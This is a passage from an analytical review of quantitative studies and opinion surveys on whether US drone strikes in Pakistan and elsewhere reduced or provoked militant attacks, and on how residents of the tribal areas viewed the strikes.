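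Haddad and colleagues did not rerun the analyses of newspapers, protests and searches with year effects, but those analyses rely on the same first-stage link between wind and strikes, so they share its weakness. Wind therefore provides little dependable evidence on how drones affected attacks or public attitudes.

### Cloud, rain and a closed air base

Saeed and Spagat tried several instruments and found that cloud, rain and the closure of an air base predicted strikes better than wind speed did. Their physical reasoning is also easier to believe, because operators watch targets through cameras and the missiles follow a laser spot that cloud can scatter. Overcast skies therefore interfere with a strike even when the aircraft can fly safely.

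In November 2011, NATO forces accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border checkpoint. Pakistani officials were under pressure to respond and closed the Shamsi base to American drones. Saeed and Spagat use the date as a second instrument because the closure made strikes harder to carry out and had no direct effect on suicide bombers.

The study covers strikes in North Waziristan and suicide bombings throughout Pakistan from July 2008 to the end of 2016. An ordinary regression again shows no significant relationship between the two. When instrumental variables are used, each strike causes an estimated 0.4 suicide bombings in the same week and 1.6 within four weeks, which the study summarises as at least one bombing per strike within a month. The corresponding estimate for deaths, from the weekly data, is about nine per strike.

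In the earlier version of their paper, Saeed and Spagat attributed 27 to 33 per cent of all suicide bombings in the period to drone strikes. The 2025 revision lowers the estimate to 18 to 26 per cent, which would still be a serious harm from the campaign.

Most of the additional bombings took place between 100 and 300 kilometres from North Waziristan, an area that includes Peshawar. Many would have fallen outside the area Johnston and Sarbahi examined. The estimated effect beyond 400 kilometres, where Lahore and Karachi are, is very small.

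Saeed and Spagat's instruments also have weaknesses. Rain can wash out mountain roads and make it harder to move a bomber or explosives out of Waziristan. Rainy weeks would then have fewer strikes and fewer bombings, and anyone using the method would wrongly conclude that strikes cause bombings.

The base closure seems to supply most of the instruments' predictive power. In a test of each instrument's contribution, the statistic is 29.06 for the closure and 6.35 for the weather. But the closure is a single event, so using it largely means comparing the years before November 2011 with the years after. If suicide bombings fell later for some other reason, such as the army's offensive in North Waziristan from 2014, the decline in drone strikes could wrongly appear to be the cause.

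Saeed and Spagat account for that offensive and two others. Their estimates fall only slightly when they add separate effects for 2011, 2012 and 2013. They leave out effects for the other years because these overlap too closely with the army's operations. This is reasonable, since it may be impossible to separate the two with these data, but it means they have not run the full test, with effects for every year, that Mahmood and Jetter's result failed.

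The studies also disagree about suicide bombings. Mahmood and Jetter found no significant increase in them, even with an instrument that showed large increases in other bombings. They suggest that preparing a suicide bomber may take longer than the two months they examined. In Saeed and Spagat's account, the bombers were already prepared, so that explanation would not apply. The two studies used different attack databases and different instruments, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

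### One study that both sides cite

Jaeger and Siddique use the order of events instead of an instrument. For each day from January 2007 to December 2010, they predict Taliban attacks in Pakistan from the strikes and attacks of the previous 21 days. If attacks are unusually common five days after a strike, for example, the estimate for the fifth day will be positive. They consider these estimates causal as long as the intelligence that determines when the CIA strikes is unrelated to the Taliban's plans. There is reason to doubt this, because meetings, arrests and quarrels can make militants both easier to hit and less active.

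In the 2011 version of their study, Jaeger and Siddique get different results depending on whether they measure the chance of any attack or the number of attacks. The chance of at least one attack is 8.2 percentage points higher on the fifth day after a strike and 8.9 points lower on the thirteenth. They interpret this as vengeance in the first week, followed by deterrence or loss of capacity in the second. The number of attacks is lower in both weeks, by 0.12 on the second day and 0.13 on the twelfth.

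They also separate strikes that killed a leader from those that did not, and find that attacks fell after both. Since a strike that kills no leader should do less damage to a group's capacity, they conclude that deterrence was strong and the loss of leaders mattered little. The abstract of the 2011 version emphasises deterrence.

A revised version appeared in 2018, with data that run into 2011. Mahmood and Jetter report that it finds an increase in Taliban attacks in the first week after a strike and a decrease in the second. They discuss it among the arguments in favour of drones, beside Johnston and Sarbahi's work. Saeed and Spagat mention only the reaction within a week and group the study with those suggesting that strikes are counterproductive. Both descriptions are defensible, because the first week can be cited as evidence of revenge, and the second week or the 2011 abstract as evidence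 of deterrence.

If attacks rise after a strike and then fall by a similar amount, militants may only have brought forward attacks they had already planned. In that case, the strikes would not have increased the total number of attacks, though the change in timing would still matter to the people killed in the first week. In the 2011 version of their paper, Jaeger and Siddique found no significant effect in Pakistan when they grouped the data by week or by month, which fits that interpretation.

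The daily effects could also be partly chance. With 21 days, one or two are likely to stand out even if strikes have no effect. The 21 estimates taken together are statistically significant, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. But it is hard to see why vengeance would peak on the fifth day, and the pattern is too irregular to support a confident claim for either side.

### When a leader dies

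Rigterink avoids the question of when strikes happen by comparing strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that were aimed at one and missed. A strike may miss because the leader has just left the room, so Rigterink treats hits and misses as close to random. Hits and misses did not differ significantly in the characteristics Rigterink checked, including the trend in the group's attacks before the strike.

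The comparison is between the change in a group's attacks after a hit and the change after a miss. It counts the group's attacks anywhere in the world, which avoids the problem of looking only near the strike. It also accounts for lasting differences between groups and for changes over time that affect all of them. The CIA's success rate followed a strong trend over the years, so a simple comparison of hits and misses would partly compare one stage of the war with another.

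Groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader to a strike than after a strike that missed its target. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, ranging from 47.7 to 70.3 per cent in those months. Rigterink rules out that groups were merely bringing planned attacks forward or replacing large attacks with small ones.

Rigterink then looks for signs that killing leaders weakened control over fighters. The largest increases were in attacks that leaders are thought to oppose, including attacks on civilians and attacks that the group did not claim. The effect was stronger in groups that relied more on central control, and the leaders' deaths were followed by infighting and signs that groups were splitting. Al-Qaeda is an earlier example of leaders and fighters wanting different things. In letters, it repeatedly told allied groups to kill fewer Muslim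 civilians, and its branch in Iraq ignored orders to stop beheading people.

Some of the evidence also fits revenge. Attacks on military targets and attacks that groups claimed also rose after a leader's death, as we would expect from groups trying to show that they can still fight. Saeed and Spagat likewise find that strikes that kill leaders provoke more suicide bombings than other strikes, although that result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A group could easily do both, with the new leader ordering a public reply while fighters he cannot reach attack a market.

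Unclaimed attacks are especially hard to interpret. Mahmood and Jetter found that they increased after strikes in general, and suggest that angry outsiders may have carried them out on their own. Rigterink would expect the same increase from existing fighters whose leaders have lost control of them. A count of unclaimed attacks therefore cannot show whether strikes create new militants or weaken control over existing ones.

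Rigterink's design measures the effect of killing a leader compared with trying and failing, not the effect of the strike itself. If a near miss frightens a leader into suspending operations, attacks will fall after misses, and attacks after hits will look high by comparison even if they have not increased. This is plausible because Jaeger and Siddique found that attacks fell after strikes that killed no leader. In that case, killing the leader would still lead to more attacks than missing him, but the campaign as a whole could be reducing violence.

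Rigterink's result is compatible with the especially sharp fall in attacks that Johnston and Sarbahi found in weeks when a leader died. A group may attack less near the strike for a few days while its members bury the dead and look for informers, then become more violent over the next few months in places that Johnston and Sarbahi did not examine.

### Attacks in the cities

Gartzke and Walsh separate terrorist attacks by location and target. Strikes that killed militants were followed by more attacks on civilians in urban areas, and they did not reduce attacks on government targets. The number of civilians killed in the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism. If attacks were mainly a response to civilian deaths, we would expect more of them after strikes that killed more civilians.

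Gartzke and Walsh attribute the shift to what militants are able to do in a city. In Waziristan, a group might ambush an army convoy on a road it has watched for years. After moving to a city, the same men would face more police and have fewer friends to hide them, and a crowded market would be an easier target than a barracks. On this account, a strike that kills only militants can still lead to civilian deaths hundreds of kilometres away.

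An increase in urban attacks does not by itself show that militants moved to the cities. Armed groups may already have had members there who could take revenge when they heard about a strike. The evidence for movement would be stronger if attacks fell in the tribal areas as they rose elsewhere. Gartzke and Walsh's result and Johnston and Sarbahi's together suggest roughly this pattern, but Mahmood and Jetter found increases both inside and outside the tribal areas. Their wind-based estimates are too fragile to establish which pattern is correct.

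The choice of targets is also mixed. Saeed and Spagat report that the suicide bombings provoked by strikes mainly hit security targets, though they also killed many civilians. This looks more like revenge on the state than the behaviour of displaced men who cannot reach the police in an unfamiliar city. Displacement may explain shootings and ordinary bombings better than suicide attacks, since a suicide bomber needs only enough local knowledge to reach the target.

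## Why studies of the same campaign disagree

Two studies of the American campaign in Pakistan can reach opposite findings and both be right if they measure different effects. The table compares the main studies.

| Study | Effect estimated | Area | Time window | Outcome | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Per strike | Struck agency and its surroundings | Week of the strike, with checks up to five weeks later | Attacks on civilians | Week-to-week timing of strikes | Fall |
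| Mir and Moore | Programme | Area under the programme | Months before and after it began | Insurgent attacks and casualties | Start and boundary of the programme | Fall |
| Jaeger and Siddique | Per strike | Whole country | 21 days | Taliban attacks | Order of events | Mixed |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Per strike | Whole country | Mainly seven days | All militant attacks | Wind | Rise |
| Saeed and Spagat | Per strike | Whole country | Up to four weeks | Suicide bombings | Cloud, rain and a base closure | Rise |
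| Rigterink | Killing a leader compared with missing him | Worldwide | Six months | Attacks by the leader's group | Hits and misses | Rise |

The two studies that find a fall mainly covered areas near the strikes, while those that find a rise covered areas farther away. But the studies also differ in method and in the outcome they measured, so the table alone cannot show which difference explains the disagreement.

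Lengthening the time window to catch slower effects weakens the assumption that chance decides when strikes happen, as Johnston and Sarbahi accept. Chance does not explain, for example, why there were far more strikes in 2010 than in 2007. The comparisons that best isolate cause and effect are therefore poor at detecting effects that take years, such as recruitment.

### Strikes that the weather can move

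Planning a strike on a specific target takes five to seven months, according to *The Effect of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan and Yemen* (Zimmerman, 2017). Weather can influence only the last step, the day the drone fires. Mahmood and Jetter therefore call their result a local average treatment effect, meaning the average effect of the strikes whose timing the weather changes.

The method can also miss the effect of strikes when bad weather only postpones them. Suppose that every strike provokes one bombing ten days later, and that cloud delays a strike from Tuesday to Friday. The bombing happens three days later than it would have, but the month has one bombing either way. An analyst who compares cloudy and clear Tuesdays over the following month would therefore find no effect. The method works better when bad weather prevents a strike altogether. Mahmood and Jetter cite American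 government figures showing that weather cancelled a fifth of Predator B drone flights from 2013 to 2016, but a cancelled flight may only delay the strike until the next one.

Using weather as an instrument also misses the anticipatory effect of a standing programme, just as weekly comparisons do, because a commander who has given up his phone is unlikely to get a new one just because the sky is cloudy. Researchers would get the same estimate whether the constant fear of drones prevented no attacks or a hundred.

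The closure of the Shamsi base, which Saeed and Spagat use alongside the weather, lasted much longer than a cloudy spell. But Zimmerman notes that the Americans launched drones from Afghanistan instead. The closure made strikes harder but did not end surveillance, so, like the weather, it does not show what would have happened without a drone programme.

### An invented campaign

Imagine that militants in one zone carry out 21 attacks a month. A drone programme begins, with ten strikes a month, and the number falls to ten. To keep the example simple, suppose that the whole fall comes from anticipation and that nothing else changes. Each strike also provokes 0.5 extra attacks elsewhere in the country. The net effect is:

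net change = change in the zone + strikes × extra attacks per strike

= −11 + (10 × 0.5) = −6 attacks a month

The campaign produces a net fall of six attacks, but two analysts can each reach a correct result without measuring it. One studies only the zone and correctly finds a fall of 11 attacks. The other has data for the whole country, uses weather as a perfect instrumental variable, and correctly finds that each strike adds 0.5 attacks.

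The result depends on how strongly militants react to each strike.

| Extra attacks per strike | Change in the zone | Change elsewhere | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −11 | +5 | −6 |
| 1.1 | −11 | +11 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −11 | +15 | +4 |

The local study would report the same success in all three cases, even though the programme increases violence in the last one.

In practice, strikes probably also prevent some attacks directly. Suppose that in the first case each strike prevents 0.2 attacks in the zone, and anticipation accounts for the other nine of the 11. A weekly study of the zone would find a fall of 0.2 attacks per strike, a national study would find a rise of 0.3, and the programme would still reduce attacks by six a month. Research on Pakistan shows roughly this pattern. Johnston and Sarbahi find a small local fall per strike, Mir and Moore find a large local fall from the programme,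 and Saeed and Spagat find a national rise per strike.

None of the estimates in the table shows how quickly militants' fear would fade if strikes became rare. An official might conclude from such numbers that the drones should stay overhead but fire less often, which would work only if the militants remained afraid.

A small difference in the number of extra attacks per strike could determine whether the real campaign did more good than harm. In the example, the effects cancel out at 1.1 extra attacks per strike, and Saeed and Spagat estimate at least one suicide bombing per strike within a month. The comparison is rough because the example counts all attacks equally, while suicide bombings are especially deadly.

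### What remains in dispute

Differences in area and type of effect can explain why Mir and Moore disagree with Saeed and Spagat, but not why Mahmood and Jetter find more attacks after strikes within the tribal areas while Johnston and Sarbahi find fewer. These last two studies both estimate the effect per strike over roughly the first week.

Even the same method can give different results. Zimmerman, then a Harvard undergraduate, applied Johnston and Sarbahi's weekly equation to the tribal areas with a different database of attacks and extended the analysis to October 2015. Attacks again fell within a week of a strike, but the probability of an attack then rose, whereas Johnston and Sarbahi had found no clear change in the later weeks. The added years or the different database could explain the difference.

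Weak instruments are a more serious problem. In the invented example, the number of extra attacks per strike is known, but in Pakistan it comes mainly from the studies that use weather as an instrument. The wind estimate collapses when other economists account for differences between years, and the estimate based on cloud and rain depends heavily on the date of one base closure. The true figure could be well above 1.1 or close to zero.

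The estimate of the programme effect has a different weakness, the lack of a good comparison area. Analysts have to use places outside the programme to infer what would have happened in Waziristan after 2008 without drones. Such a place should have had similar trends in violence and been unaffected by the drones. The neighbouring agencies were the most similar, but the army was fighting in some of them and militants could move there from Waziristan. Punjab was farther away but had a much stronger state and no comparable sanctuary for militants.

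Displacement can make a programme look more effective than it is. Suppose attacks fall by 11 a month in the zone where the programme operates, while militants who leave it carry out three more a month in the comparison area. An analyst who subtracts the change in the comparison area from the change in the zone will report a fall of 14, although the country has only eight fewer attacks a month. Johnston and Sarbahi found no reliable sign of displacement within 150 kilometres, so the error may be small for nearby comparison areas.

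### What reviews of the literature conclude

According to NPR, Walsh's 2013 review found that little was known about how well drones punish and deter. One fairly consistent finding was that strikes in Pakistan did little to raise or lower insurgent violence in Afghanistan, although reducing it was one of the campaign's aims. Walsh suggested that some insurgent groups may be large and resilient enough to survive the deaths of leaders and ordinary fighters.

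*Drone Strikes and Evidence-Based Counterterrorism* (Regan 2022) summarises more than 60 studies of targeted killing in Pakistan and elsewhere. The studies generally indicate that strikes can reduce attacks and deaths nearby for one to four weeks, provided that the strikes and intensive surveillance continue. The evidence on retaliation is mixed, and some of it suggests that militants bring planned attacks forward without carrying out more of them. Many studies find no relationship between civilian casualties and later attacks.

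An individual strike seems to matter for one to four weeks, but the effect of the programme as a whole can continue as long as militants expect more strikes. The mixed record on retaliation is also hard to interpret, because counting the studies on each side gives equal weight to those that could have detected distant retaliation and those that could not.

Regan also finds no discernible effect on the total number of attacks by al-Qaeda worldwide. Its affiliates can act without instructions from the leadership, and it was already mature when the strikes began, whereas research on other campaigns suggests that killing leaders works best early in a group's life. But the strikes did weaken the leadership in Pakistan, the part of al-Qaeda most committed to attacking the West. That leadership helped coordinate five major attacks on Western targets between 2002 and 2005, and organised six more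 between 2006 and 2013 that the authorities stopped. As of 2022, Regan knew of no later plots. He thinks the strikes probably contributed, although stronger Western defences mattered more. A study of attacks in Pakistan would not count this benefit.

*Were Drone Strikes Effective*, a review of al-Qaeda leaders' declassified Arabic correspondence, concludes that strikes lowered the quality of the group's personnel, made it communicate less and eventually forced it to leave the tribal areas. These effects took years of pressure and were sometimes incomplete, so comparing one week with the next would miss most of the decline. However, the letters cover only one organisation, and its flight from Waziristan does not show what other groups did to Pakistanis.

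More recent writers still describe the evidence as divided. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) sorts the quantitative studies into those that find no significant support for militants or added violence, those that find short spikes in violence, and those that find violence spreading as militant command breaks down. It puts Jaeger and Siddique, whom both sides cite, in the first group.

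*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive* covers the eighteen countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019, and finds that armed drone programmes are associated with significant reductions in terrorism. This is closer to the effect of a whole programme than most of the Pakistan estimates, but it concerns terrorism in the countries that own the drones. For the American campaign, that means attacks suffered by the United States, which could fall even if violence in Waziristan rose.

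In the Modern War Institute's *Do Targeted Strikes Work*, Regan writes that local opposition to strikes can make residents less willing to provide information and undermine the perceived legitimacy of fragile partner governments. None of these counts of attacks would include that cost.

### Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan

In Yemen, Zimmerman found the opposite of the short-term fall in Pakistan. The probability of an attack by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch rose within the first week after a strike, then returned to normal. The study covers 16 provinces from April 2011 to December 2015 and uses the same weekly equation as the Pakistan analysis.

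This is weak evidence that strikes provoke more retaliation in Yemen. Al-Qaeda was capturing territory there at the start of the period, and Bertolotti and colleagues note that American strikes increased in response, peaking in 2012 during the Yemeni government's counter-offensives. As in the tribal areas, the equation cannot account for a battle that brings both strikes and attacks to one province in the same week. Zimmerman also counted attacks by any group in Pakistan but only al-Qaeda's attacks in Yemen, so the two results are not directly comparable.

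In *Air Supremacy Is Not Enough*, Baronchelli, Foresta and colleagues (2025) studied Somalia and Yemen from 2016 to 2020. Partly because strikes and attacks were infrequent, they used a Cox model, which estimates how an event such as a strike changes the chance of a subsequent attack at any given moment. They found that drone strikes and other air strikes both had very limited effects on terrorist attacks, and concluded that control of the air is not enough to defeat armed groups. The result gives little support to the idea that strikes either deter or provoke attacks, though the study could have missed an anticipatory effect.

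*We set out to uncover the hidden costs of US airstrikes*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who studied the campaign in Somalia, argues that results usually depend on the targeted group and the kind of conflict. They note that killing leaders sometimes reduces violence and sometimes sets off revenge killings that endanger civilians.

Jaeger and Siddique found that strikes in Pakistan had no significant effect on militant attacks in Afghanistan, which is consistent with Walsh's review. Johnston and Sarbahi discuss a 2014 study of strikes inside Afghanistan by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found more insurgent attacks on the American-led coalition after air strikes of all kinds. For drones alone, his estimates were still positive but statistically insignificant in five of six models.

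Johnston and Sarbahi say their own result differs partly because insurgents in Afghanistan could protect their reputation by attacking coalition troops, while militants in Pakistan's tribal areas had few soldiers within reach. This is reasonable, but their data leave out attacks on military targets, so they could not have detected such retaliation in Pakistan even if it was common.

The published results may also not apply to the current campaign in Somalia. The Soufan Center (2026) reports 126 American strikes there in 2025, and Baronchelli and colleagues' data end five years before that. If Mir is right that drones weaken armed groups only when surveillance is sustained and strikes follow quickly, a campaign at that pace could have effects that a sparser one did not.

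## What residents of strike zones say about drones

Counts of attacks cannot show whether people living under drones think the attackers have any right to use force there. Studies of Pakistani opinion disagree about as widely as studies that count bombings. In a 2010 survey of the tribal areas, three-quarters of respondents opposed American strikes, but in interviews with people from North Waziristan five years later, almost four-fifths endorsed them.

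### National polls

Critics of the strikes have relied heavily on polls by the Pew Research Center. For the center's *A Less Gloomy Mood in Pakistan* (2014), interviewers asked 1,203 adults whether they approved of the United States using drones to target extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Three per cent approved, 66 per cent disapproved and 30 per cent gave no opinion. Yet 21 per cent agreed that the strikes were necessary to defend Pakistan from extremist groups, so at least 18 per cent considered the strikes necessary without saying they approved of them.

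For security reasons, the interviewers did not visit the tribal areas or the unstable parts of two neighbouring provinces. Adding the tribal areas would not have helped much, because a proportional sample of this size would have contained about 24 of their residents. The tribal areas held about 2 per cent of Pakistan's population, according to Daniel Silverman's *Does U.S. drone warfare in countries like Pakistan really cause blowback* (The Monkey Cage, 2018).

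Many Pakistanis outside the tribal areas knew little about the strikes. Fair, Kaltenthaler and Miller note in *You Say Pakistanis All Hate the Drone War* that only 35 per cent of Pew's 2010 sample said they knew of the drone programme. Men, people with more schooling and those with internet access were more likely to know of it. Among those who knew, the less educated were more likely to oppose the strikes, which Fair and colleagues attribute to hostile coverage in Urdu-language media.

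The results therefore depend heavily on who is counted. In 2012, according to Pew Research Center's *Pakistani Public Opinion Ever More Critical of U.S.*, 97 per cent of those who had heard of the strikes called them a bad thing. But only 55 per cent had heard of them, so the critics made up about 53 per cent of everyone interviewed. In both 2013 and 2014, about two-thirds of the whole sample disapproved, so lack of awareness matters less in those polls.

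Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, argues that the strikes also damaged Pakistanis' opinion of the United States. Unfavourable views rose from 56 per cent in 2006 to 80 per cent in 2012, then fell to 59 per cent in 2014, after President Obama had cut the number of strikes. Butt accepts that this is only a correlation, and the timing fits only loosely. Strikes peaked in 2010, two years before unfavourable views did, and between those peaks American forces killed Osama bin Laden on Pakistani soil and NATO killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. In 2014, unfavourable views fell by 13 percentage points but favourable views rose by only three, and most of the change came from people who no longer gave an opinion.

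### Two surveys inside the tribal areas

*Public Opinion in Pakistan's Tribal Regions* (2010), published by the New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, reports a poll that Ken Ballen, Peter Bergen and Patrick Doherty organised in the tribal areas. In June and July 2010, interviewers from the Pakistani organisation CAMP visited randomly chosen households in 120 villages across all seven agencies. They approached 1,294 people, and 1,000 agreed to answer.

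The Aryana Institute for Regional Research and Advocacy, a think tank of researchers and activists from the region, carried out an earlier survey in the winter of 2008–09. Taj (2010), a member of the institute, reports in *A survey of Drone Attacks in Pakistan* that five teams took 650 questionnaires to towns in North Waziristan, South Waziristan and Kurram, and that 550 people working in business, education, health and transport answered them.

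| | Pew Research Center, 2014 | New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, 2010 | Aryana Institute, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Pakistan without the tribal areas | All seven tribal agencies | Five places in three agencies |
| Sample | 1,203 adults, random | 1,000 adults, random | 550 people in four kinds of work |
| Support for American strikes | 3% approve, 66% disapprove | 22% support, 75% oppose | No question |
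| Whom the strikes kill | 67% agree that they kill too many innocent people | 16% say militants, 48% civilians, 33% both | 52% say strikes are accurate, 48% say they are not |
| Usefulness | 21% agree that they are necessary to defend Pakistan, 46% disagree | 28% call more drone attacks an important goal for Pakistan's government, 64% an unimportant one | 60% say they damage militant groups, 40% say they do not |

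The Aryana survey had five questions, none about whether people supported the strikes, yet advocates of drones have cited it as proof of local support. Someone could believe that drones usually hit militants and still want the strikes to stop. Respondents were also almost evenly split on whether the strikes were accurate, and the sample left out farmers and labourers. Sources report the accuracy figure differently. Drone Wars UK's *British citizen killed by drone strike as Pakistan opposition to drones increases* (2010) cites a BBC report that 80 per cent of residents in an Aryana survey thought the strikes accurate, while The Express Tribune's *Drone myth put to rest* (2011) gives the same 52 per cent as Taj.

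The two surveys may also have caught different stages of the campaign, since strikes had become far more frequent by 2010.

The 2010 poll used a much better sampling method, but it does not describe the most heavily bombed places very well. In North and South Waziristan, where nearly all the missiles fell, CAMP could interview only men. Many of the other respondents lived in agencies that had seen few strikes or none, and the published results are not broken down by agency.

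CAMP's own 2011 survey breaks down responses by agency. Tahir and Ahmad, two doctoral students who have conducted their own interviews in the region, report that 63 per cent of all respondents said drone strikes were never justified. The figure was 58 per cent in North Waziristan, the most frequently struck agency, and 71 per cent in South Waziristan, the second most frequently struck. In North Waziristan, 16 per cent considered strikes always or sometimes justified. The political scientist Aqil Shah puts that figure at 21 per cent and stresses that it was the highest in any agency.

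### Whether fear distorted the polls

Shah and Taj argue that people in the tribal areas could not safely tell a pollster that they supported drones. Militants controlled many of the villages and killed suspected informers. Taj writes in *An unethical survey on FATA* that an honest answer could have meant immediate beheading. Taj also repeats accusations that CAMP fabricated data, but offers no evidence beyond what other researchers and local people had said.

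Other answers in the 2010 poll suggest that fear of the Taliban does not fully explain the answers about drones. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they opposed the presence of Pakistani Taliban fighters, and the same share supported the Pakistani army in pursuing militants. Fewer than 1 per cent said they would vote for the Taliban or al-Qaeda. Someone who expected the Taliban to learn their answers would surely have been more careful about these questions than about drones.

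Some respondents were careful about what they said. About 12 per cent gave no view on the Pakistani Taliban's presence, compared with 3 per cent on drones. Opposing drones was also the safest position, because the militants and the Pakistani government both publicly condemned the strikes. The poll therefore probably understates support. But support would equal opposition only if more than a third of the people who said they opposed the strikes actually supported them.

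Fear of the army could distort answers too. In the poll, 79 per cent said that government by the Pakistani military was an important goal for the tribal areas. Yet displaced people told Taj that the army had caused most of the damage there and was deliberately sparing the militants. Villagers might have hesitated to say this to a pollster they didn't know.

Displacement is another source of error. Military operations had emptied much of Orakzai and the whole Mehsud area of South Waziristan by the summer of 2010, so a poll of people still at home missed those who had fled. Shah also makes this criticism, but Butt replies that Shah's own interviewees were a non-random sample of a displaced population.

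### Shah's interviews with people from North Waziristan

Shah (2018) argues in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback* that there is little or no evidence that drone strikes significantly affect militant recruitment in Pakistan. He interviewed 167 adults from North Waziristan whom he considered well informed. According to Saeed and Spagat, 71 per cent said drone strikes did not create new militants, 8 per cent said they did, and the rest were unsure.

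Shah used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests others. In a reply to Tahir and Ahmad, he explains that people in a war zone are more willing to talk about drones after an introduction from someone they trust. He spread the interviews across occupations and looked for different kinds of people within each, for example both nationalist and Islamist politicians. He acknowledges that the sample does not represent the population.

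A random sample matters less when interviewees can report on many people besides themselves. Shah (2018), in *Drone Blowback*, reasons that families in North Waziristan are so closely connected that locals would know why a neighbour had joined the militants. Most of his interviewees knew of someone in their clan or village with links to militancy, but none attributed those links to a relative's death in a strike. One elder had heard rumours of people joining for that reason and thought they might be true, but he said, "I know almost every family in my area", and he knew of no case there.

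This is useful evidence about one path into militancy, but it would not cover a young man who joined because a strike killed his neighbours or because he resented foreign aircraft over his village. The people best able to describe a recruit's motives are also unlikely to appear in the sample. A father whose son joined the Taliban after a strike has good reason to avoid the interview, or to say that the Taliban forced his son to join.

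Saeed and Spagat object that the sample leans towards tribal elders, lawyers, reporters, officials and students. The Taliban targeted such people, who may therefore have welcomed the strikes more than their neighbours did. Shah's account of his first 147 interviews, which Dawn published in 2016, partly answers this objection. Local members of two parties that campaigned against drones told him that their national leaders exaggerated the civilian deaths. This suggests that people did not simply repeat their party's position, although local party members are not typical villagers either.

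In those 147 interviews, 79 per cent of respondents endorsed drones and 64 per cent believed that they accurately targeted militants. Fewer than 15 per cent agreed that Pashtun custom obliges a victim's family to take revenge. Over a dozen interviewees who said drones had killed their relatives wanted redress rather than revenge. Nearly a quarter of all respondents said that drones harmed residents psychologically, so some people who endorsed the strikes may also have suffered from them.

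For recruitment elsewhere in Pakistan, Shah cites a 2017 police survey of 500 detained militants in the southern province of Sindh. When asked what finally drew them to a banned group, 41 per cent gave economic reasons, 40 per cent religious reasons and 16 per cent psychological ones. But when the police asked why they had begun to consider violence justified, 41 per cent mentioned Western opposition to Islam, which could easily include anger about drones. The answers may also be unreliable because the detainees were speaking to their captors.

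### Residents who changed their minds

*Precise and Popular* (Ansari 2022) reports interviews with 116 people from across the tribal areas, two-thirds of whom favoured the American drone programme. Many of these supporters had opposed it at first. They remembered the strikes under President Bush as frightening and inaccurate, with women and children among the dead, and said they came to accept the drone strikes between 2009 and 2011.

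The main reason they gave was that the later strikes mostly killed militants. Ansari attributes the improvement to better drones, more analysts and linguists, and more training for operators. Residents couldn't see these changes directly, only whose houses the missiles hit. A man from North Waziristan said that drones had flown over his village for weeks without firing because there were no militants there. He thought he was safe because of how he and his neighbours behaved, and selective violence works only if people believe this.

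Supporters also compared the drones with the alternatives. The Taliban had imposed brutal punishments, and neither local militias nor the army had driven them out. One resident of South Waziristan called the drone "a justice-delivering technology" because people there had no way to defend themselves.

Polls from the same years do not show this growing acceptance of drones. In a table that Butt compiled, support for drones in CAMP's surveys of the tribal areas fell from 29 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2011, and a different survey found 27 per cent support in 2017. The steep drop may reflect differences in the questions asked. In March 2011, missiles killed more than 40 people at a tribal council in Datta Khel, North Waziristan, a strike that Ansari's supporters mentioned as an exception.

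Memory might explain part of the difference. People looking back after the Taliban had lost control of the area know that the danger receded, and may remember supporting the drones earlier than they did. The mix of interviewees may also matter. Ansari spoke to many elders, students, journalists and lawyers, and found some sympathy for al-Qaeda and related groups among poorer families and supporters of religious parties. A sample with more of these families and party supporters would probably have shown less support for the drones.

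### Why people far away think worse of the strikes

Silverman argues that people near the strikes have a reason to form accurate beliefs about drones that people far away lack. A shopkeeper in Lahore runs no risk by being wrong about drones, so if he already distrusts Americans, he will readily believe that they bomb indiscriminately. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A shopkeeper in Miran Shah may dislike Americans just as much, but his safety depends on knowing whom the drones hit, which gives him what Silverman calls an accuracy motive.

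In research on the American-led air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq, Iraqis who had lived under the bombing were much less likely to believe false stories about it than Iraqis who had not.

The theory fits the interviews by Shah and Ansari better than the polls. In the 2010 survey of the tribal areas, only 16 per cent of respondents said that strikes mainly killed militants, although many of those surveyed lived outside the districts that were hit. In CAMP's 2011 survey, respondents in North Waziristan were less hostile to drones than those in the tribal areas as a whole, but respondents in South Waziristan were more hostile.

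People who want accurate information may not be able to get it. Residents told Taj that after a strike the militants usually sealed off the site, kept even the victims' relatives away, and removed what they wanted before anyone else could look. Neighbours might know who had been renting the house but could easily be unsure who had died in it.

People far from the strikes may be less misinformed than Silverman suggests. Pew asked whether drones kill "too many innocent people", which calls for a moral judgement as well as a factual one. A respondent who knew that strikes had killed 300 civilians and 2,000 militants could reasonably say yes.

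An attacker can lose access to a country because of what voters far from the strikes believe about drones, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Silverman connects these beliefs with protests and riots, the closure of drone bases and NATO supply routes, and the rise of Imran Khan, who campaigned against drones and became prime minister in 2018. The Shamsi base closed after NATO killed Pakistani soldiers, so anger about drones was at most part of the reason for that closure.

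### Opposition, recruitment and legitimacy

Most people who oppose drone strikes do not support the militants. In the 2010 poll of the tribal areas, 77 per cent opposed the presence of al-Qaeda's foreign fighters, about the same share as opposed the strikes. But 59 per cent said that suicide attacks on the American military were often or sometimes justified, compared with 12 per cent for attacks on Pakistani soldiers and police. People who think attacks on American forces are justified may never join a militant group, but they may be less likely to report a neighbour who is planning to cross into Afghanistan to fight.

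Support for drones can also be only a preference for them over other weapons. Shah says that many residents prefer drones to artillery, which is less discriminating. Tahir and Ahmad reply that asking people whether they would rather die by drone or at the hands of the army offers them only "macabre" choices. The preference still shows which kind of force people think is less likely to kill them, but not whether they think the United States has a right to use either.

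Few researchers have asked about that right directly. Taj claims to have asked almost all of more than 2,000 people from the tribal areas about sovereignty, of whom over two-thirds said that the strikes did not violate Pakistan's sovereignty. They reasoned that Pakistan had already lost the territory to the Taliban and al-Qaeda. These were informal conversations by an open supporter of the strikes, so the percentage means little, but the argument is still a claim about legitimacy. It would lose its force once the Pakistani state regained control.

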